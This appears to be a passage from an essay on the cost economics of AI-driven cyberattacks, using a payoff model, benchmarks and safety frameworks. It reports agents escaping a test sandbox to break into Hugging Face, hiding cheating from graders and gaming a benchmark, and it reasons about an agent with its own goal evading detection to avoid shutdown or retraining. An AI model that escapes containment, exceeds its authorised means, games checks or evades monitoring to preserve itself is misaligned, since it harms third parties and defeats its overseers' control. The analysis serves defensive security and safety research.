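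If people direct a superhuman agent, they choose its goal and face any punishment. In the attacker's expected payoff, pV − c − dL, the value of success (V) and the loss if caught (L) then stay roughly as they are today, and the agent mainly changes the chance of success (p), the cost (c) and the chance of detection (d). A ransomware gang with a superhuman hacker, for example, would still have to contact its victims to get paid. If the agent pursues its own goal, every term can change, and outsiders would know even less about its V and L than about a spy agency's.

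### Why it might still use a stolen password

The argument that a superhuman agent would behave like today's attackers relies on limited resources, not human psychology. If a stolen password and a new exploit are equally likely to work and equally likely to attract attention, the password leaves the agent more time and computing power for whatever it wants to do next. This is true however skilled the agent is, as long as both are limited.

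A test that went wrong in July 2026 offers some evidence. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards switched off, on a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must exploit a real software flaw to retrieve a secret code. OpenAI found that agents running on an unreleased research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol had escaped the isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they had inferred that the answers might be there. OpenAI had set the goal but hadn't approved the means, so the incident falls somewhere between the case of an agent under human direction and that of an agent with its own goal.

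The agents used both known and new routes. They reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a service that supplied their software packages. Once online, they collected Hugging Face users' credentials that were already public, including 14 in one dataset, and combined them with flaws in the company's own systems. On 19 July, agents found that a machine at OpenAI ran a version of Linux with a recently published flaw. They downloaded the existing exploit and adapted it.

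The agents also seem to have switched methods when the intended one didn't work. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 (22 percent) had not been solved by any model, but these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised.

This is roughly what a cost-minimizing attacker would do, but nobody designed it as an experiment, and the records don't show that the agents compared costs. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded its models for getting around the limits of a task, so the agents may have been repeating behavior that had been rewarded before.

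Benchmarks rarely test the choice between known and new routes. *ExploitGym* (2026) rules it out by counting a run only if the agent used the intended flaw. That rule may have made the attack on Hugging Face worse. According to *AI Safety* (2026), the agents had already found a way to calculate the codes without exploiting anything. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) argues that impossible tasks therefore can't explain the attack. But under the published rules, a correct code wasn't enough, so an agent might have thought it also needed a real solution.

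*AgentCyberRange* (2026) gave agents somewhat more freedom. Agents attacking web applications sometimes reported real flaws that weren't among the benchmark's targets. Some were already public, and others were zero-days, including one in ComfyUI, a widely used program for generating images and other media with AI. An agent that searches a program from scratch may need about as much effort to find a public flaw as an unknown one. If so, targeting a known flaw saves effort only when somebody has published its details or an exploit and the agent looks for them.

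### Cost, time and the number of victims

Skilled labor accounts for most of the cost of a new exploit, and a superhuman agent would replace it with computing time. The agent would still have to obtain the software it wants to study, and it may need a copy of the target's equipment to check that an exploit works. An unusual industrial controller could therefore stay fairly expensive to attack even if attacking phones became cheap.

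Lower costs also make longer attacks worthwhile. In Allodi's toy model of an attack on an industrial plant, suppose AI cut the cost of reaching the machinery from 200 to 20. An intruder who already had half the value from the office computers could then spend up to 3.7 units of time on it, instead of 0.87. One who already had three quarters, for whom continuing was never worthwhile before, could spend up to 2.9.

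The work may also take less time. OpenAI's agents needed less than 13 hours to get from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrative control across several. But a system that expects its developer to replace it within months has reason to hurry and would tend to prefer a ready-made exploit, while one that could run undisturbed for years could wait for something better.

Cheaper exploits could also make little-used programs worth attacking. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* points out that a program with 10,000 users is easier to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times easier, so attackers have concentrated on popular software. To test whether language models could change this, the researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model flagged 54 as vulnerable, and people confirmed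 flaws in 19 of them, three of high severity.

The model cost $270, or $90 for each high-severity flaw. At 1,000 users per extension, an attacker would need to make 9 cents from each user to cover that. But the $90 leaves out the work of checking the model's reports. If an expert paid $150 an hour had spent an hour on each of the 54 reports, the cost would have risen to $2,790 per high-severity flaw, and the attacker would need $2.79 from each user. The researchers judged such attacks unprofitable in 2025 but expected models to take over the checking. Agents in the 2026 attacks on retailers could already test many of their own findings.

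The paper also looks at ways to make more money from each victim. Most ransomware treats all victims alike because studying each person's files takes too long. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the emails of 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, and asked it to describe everyone each employee wrote to. It correctly worked out that one employee was having an affair with a colleague. Processing all the emails would have cost several thousand dollars.

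If that means $3,000, the attacker spent $20 per employee and found one good blackmail target, who would have to pay more than $3,000 to make the search worthwhile. At a hundredth of the price, anything more than $30 would be enough. The researchers point out that one small model was more than 100 times cheaper than the original GPT-4 was at launch, and better at finding passwords in the same emails.

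Blackmail of this sort is an old crime, but backups, a standard defence against ransomware, don't prevent it. Even perfect backups can restore encrypted files but can't make a secret private again. A defender's list may therefore need new entries when AI makes an old goal profitable, even if the intruder gets in by a familiar route.

### An agent that can't afford to be noticed

A ransomware gang can survive getting caught in one network, but a system with its own goal might not if discovery led people to shut it down or retrain it. Such an agent would care less about c and much more about d, especially if it needed to break into many networks. The table uses the detection rates from the first section's example and adds an invented rate of 1 percent for an agent that logs in with a stolen account and imitates its owner's habits.

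| Route | Chance of detection per break-in | Chance of staying unnoticed through 10 break-ins | Through 50 break-ins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N-day exploit | 10% | 35% | 0.5% |
| Bought password | 5% | 60% | 8% |
| New zero-day | 2% | 82% | 36% |
| Login that imitates the account's owner | 1% | 90% | 61% |

A cautious agent might therefore prefer a new exploit, which security products don't yet recognize, or an ordinary login, which looks like normal work. The safer choice depends on the victim. If a company monitors its logins closely but rarely checks its routers, the agent would be more likely to use a router zero-day.

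An ordinary method can also hide who the intruder is. Investigators who find a stolen password will probably suspect a criminal, while a series of sophisticated new exploits would suggest an unusually capable attacker. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents might be responsible until 20 July.

A high enough L can rule out every route. If the agent would lose 100 times as much from discovery as it would gain from success, a 1 percent chance of detection cancels the benefit of a certain success. The agent would do better to wait, so a long period without attacks wouldn't show that it was harmless. But if copies of the agent were running elsewhere, losing one might matter very little to it, so it could be careless.

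OpenAI's agents weren't cautious in this way. They set off an alert in June by scanning the internal network, and in early July their activity crashed the service they were using to communicate. OpenAI eventually stopped all training and use of the research model, which is close to the heaviest penalty a model can face. The agents did sometimes try to hide their cheating from automated graders, though OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers. An agent with a lasting goal and better judgment might behave very differently.

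A superhuman agent's goal could also make it a targeted attacker. An attacker who wants money can take it from any victim, but a system that wanted to avoid retraining would have to get into its own developer's computers. It would start with some access, and using that access may be the easiest known route. OpenAI's agents, for example, built their first message board with credentials that OpenAI had issued to them, without exploiting any flaw.

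Factors other than cost can also change an agent's choice. In a later test, OpenAI found that its models could become more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. The exploits were presumably no harder to carry out, but the agents were much less inclined to use them.

### The attacker pays the lower price

An attack is profitable when pV is greater than c + dL, which means that the target must be worth more than

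**(c + dL)/p**

to the attacker. This is the route's full price. It includes the risk of detection and the cost of failed attempts. If K is the full price of the cheapest known route still open and N is that of the cheapest new one, a company is unprofitable to attack only if its value is below

**min(K, N)**

When the company closes every known route, the attacker's price rises from K to N, or stays at N if N was already lower.

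Suppose the known route costs 1 and the new one costs 100. A defender who closes every known route makes the attack 100 times as expensive. If the new route costs 3, the same work makes the attack only three times as expensive. Suppose also that every company is worth at least 1 to the attacker, a third are worth more than 3, and 1 percent are worth more than 100. Closing the known routes everywhere would then protect 99 percent of companies if the new route costs 100, and 67 percent if it costs 3.

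Breach records look almost the same in these two situations. If every company leaves a known route open, attackers will use known routes in every breach, whether the new route costs 100 or 3. Suppose instead that every company is worth 50 to an attacker and that 10 percent have closed all their known routes. Those companies are safe if the new route costs 100, but attackers break into them anyway if it costs 3. In that second case, known techniques still account for 90 percent of breaches, even though closing the known routes protects nobody.

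The past dominance of known techniques is evidence that they were cheaper and that many systems were vulnerable to them. It doesn't show that attackers were unable to invent others, since Clop and the state groups used new flaws when these were worth the price.

A 99 percent cut in direct costs made the zero-day the ransomware gang's most profitable route. Comparing the full prices before and after that cut shows how it changes the value of patching.

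| Route | Full price before | Full price after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bought password | $36,667 | $33,367 |
| N-day exploit | $114,286 | $57,714 |
| New zero-day | $1,115,556 | $15,556 |

Closing the two known routes protected a victim worth $500,000 before the cut in labor costs, but it no longer affects the price of an attack. Most of the remaining price of using the password comes from the risk of getting caught, which cheaper labor doesn't reduce.

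### Which stages get cheaper

This result depends on AI cutting the cost of new exploits in particular. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, presents a method for identifying which stages of an attack a model makes cheaper. It argues that the main danger is a sharp fall in the cost of stages that used to require a lot of time, money or skill.

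They compare their method to measuring inflation with a basket of goods. Theirs holds seven common types of attack, including phishing, SQL injection and zero-day attacks, which they chose after studying more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They then used Mandiant's records and a study of experts to find each attack's bottlenecks, the stages that give attackers the most trouble, and tested a model on tasks that require the skills needed at those stages. The last step is to combine the results into a score for how much the model could lower the cost of whole attacks.

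In early 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 test tasks. It solved 40 percent of those involving skills such as avoiding detection, but only 6.25 percent of those involving exploiting vulnerabilities. To see why that difference matters, consider a hypothetical attack in which a known way in costs $1,000, a new one costs $100,000, and everything after entry costs $20,000.

| What AI makes 99 percent cheaper | Total by the known route | Total by the new route | Added by closing the known route |
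| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | $21,000 | $120,000 | $99,000 |
| Everything after entry | $1,200 | $100,200 | $99,000 |
| Developing the new exploit | $21,000 | $21,000 | $0 |

AI help with the later stages of an attack makes every unpatched company cheaper to attack, but patching still adds as much to the attacker's costs as before. Gemini's results were closer to that case. Claude Mythos and later models are much better at developing exploits, which moves the costs towards those in the last row of the table.

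Rodriguez and colleagues expected attackers to adapt as costs changed, and planned to keep updating the basket. The basket can include zero-days as a type of attack, so the method can track the price of new flaws. But it can't include a kind of attack that no one has thought of yet.

### Cyber thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

AI developers face a similar problem when they decide in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for cybersecurity. A model reaches "High" if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It reaches "Critical" if it can do either of the following without human help:

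- develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems;
- plan and carry out new attack strategies against well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

In setting its High threshold, OpenAI partly assumed that attackers would use known techniques, since the harm it describes is a larger volume of "existing cyberattacks". But new flaws can also count towards the threshold. OpenAI explained in a later post that the level includes models that can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems.

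The Critical threshold isn't limited to known routes. OpenAI considers new operations the most serious threat because they are "unpredictable and scarce". If AI made them cheap, they would no longer be scarce, but they would be more dangerous because defenders would face many more of them.

OpenAI's models have since reached that level. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI later confirmed the classification, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold*.

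Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) bases its critical levels on "the main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. These paths can include zero-days, because people know that zero-days exist even if they don't know what the next one will be. A strategy that nobody has foreseen is harder to include. Google treats cyberattacks as misuse by people and assesses misalignment separately, so an agent that hacked for its own purposes would fall partly under each category.

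The main thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned systems, and automated research, not cyberattacks specifically. Anthropic does distinguish known weapons from novel ones, and recommends stronger protection against models that could help a team develop a novel weapon.

### Will the price gap last?

People who expect attackers to keep relying on known techniques can point out that even the Hugging Face attack was fairly conventional. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* called its techniques "mundane" and argued that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper without changing how they work. OpenAI similarly concluded that strong authentication, limited permissions and separation between systems are as important as before. These measures defend against known techniques,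 but they can also limit what an intruder gains from a new flaw.

Known routes are also getting easier to use. *CyberBinGym* (2026) tested whether agents could turn patches into exploits for the flaws the patches had fixed. OpenAI's Codex completed 20 percent of the tasks and Claude 6 percent, while Kimi, a Chinese model, completed none. All three identified the underlying flaw more often than they exploited it, by 64 to 79 percentage points. If both known and new routes get easier while defenders fix the easiest new flaws, attackers may keep preferring known routes for a long time.

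However, a known route can stay cheaper than a new one even when the defender is no longer safe. Suppose a known route costs an attacker 1 and a new one costs 100, and AI cuts both prices a hundredfold, to 0.01 and 1. The new route still costs 100 times as much, so breach records would still show attackers using known techniques. But a company that closes every known route now raises the price of an attack only to 1, which is what the easiest attack used to cost. If breaching the company is worth 50 to an attacker, closing the known routes no longer makes an attack unprofitable.

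Defenders can still raise the price of routes they don't know about. After the 99 percent cut, the gang's zero-day had a full price of $15,556. Suppose the victim's monitoring now catches four out of five intruders, however they got in, and stops them before they do any harm. The chance of success falls to 20 percent and the chance of detection rises to 80 percent, so the full price becomes ($10,000 + 0.8 × $200,000)/0.2, or $850,000. The gang expects to make $500,000, so it would leave this victim alone.

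That defence works only if a superhuman agent can't evade the monitoring and has something to lose. If L were zero, the same monitoring would raise the price to just $50,000, and the agent could keep trying until it got through.
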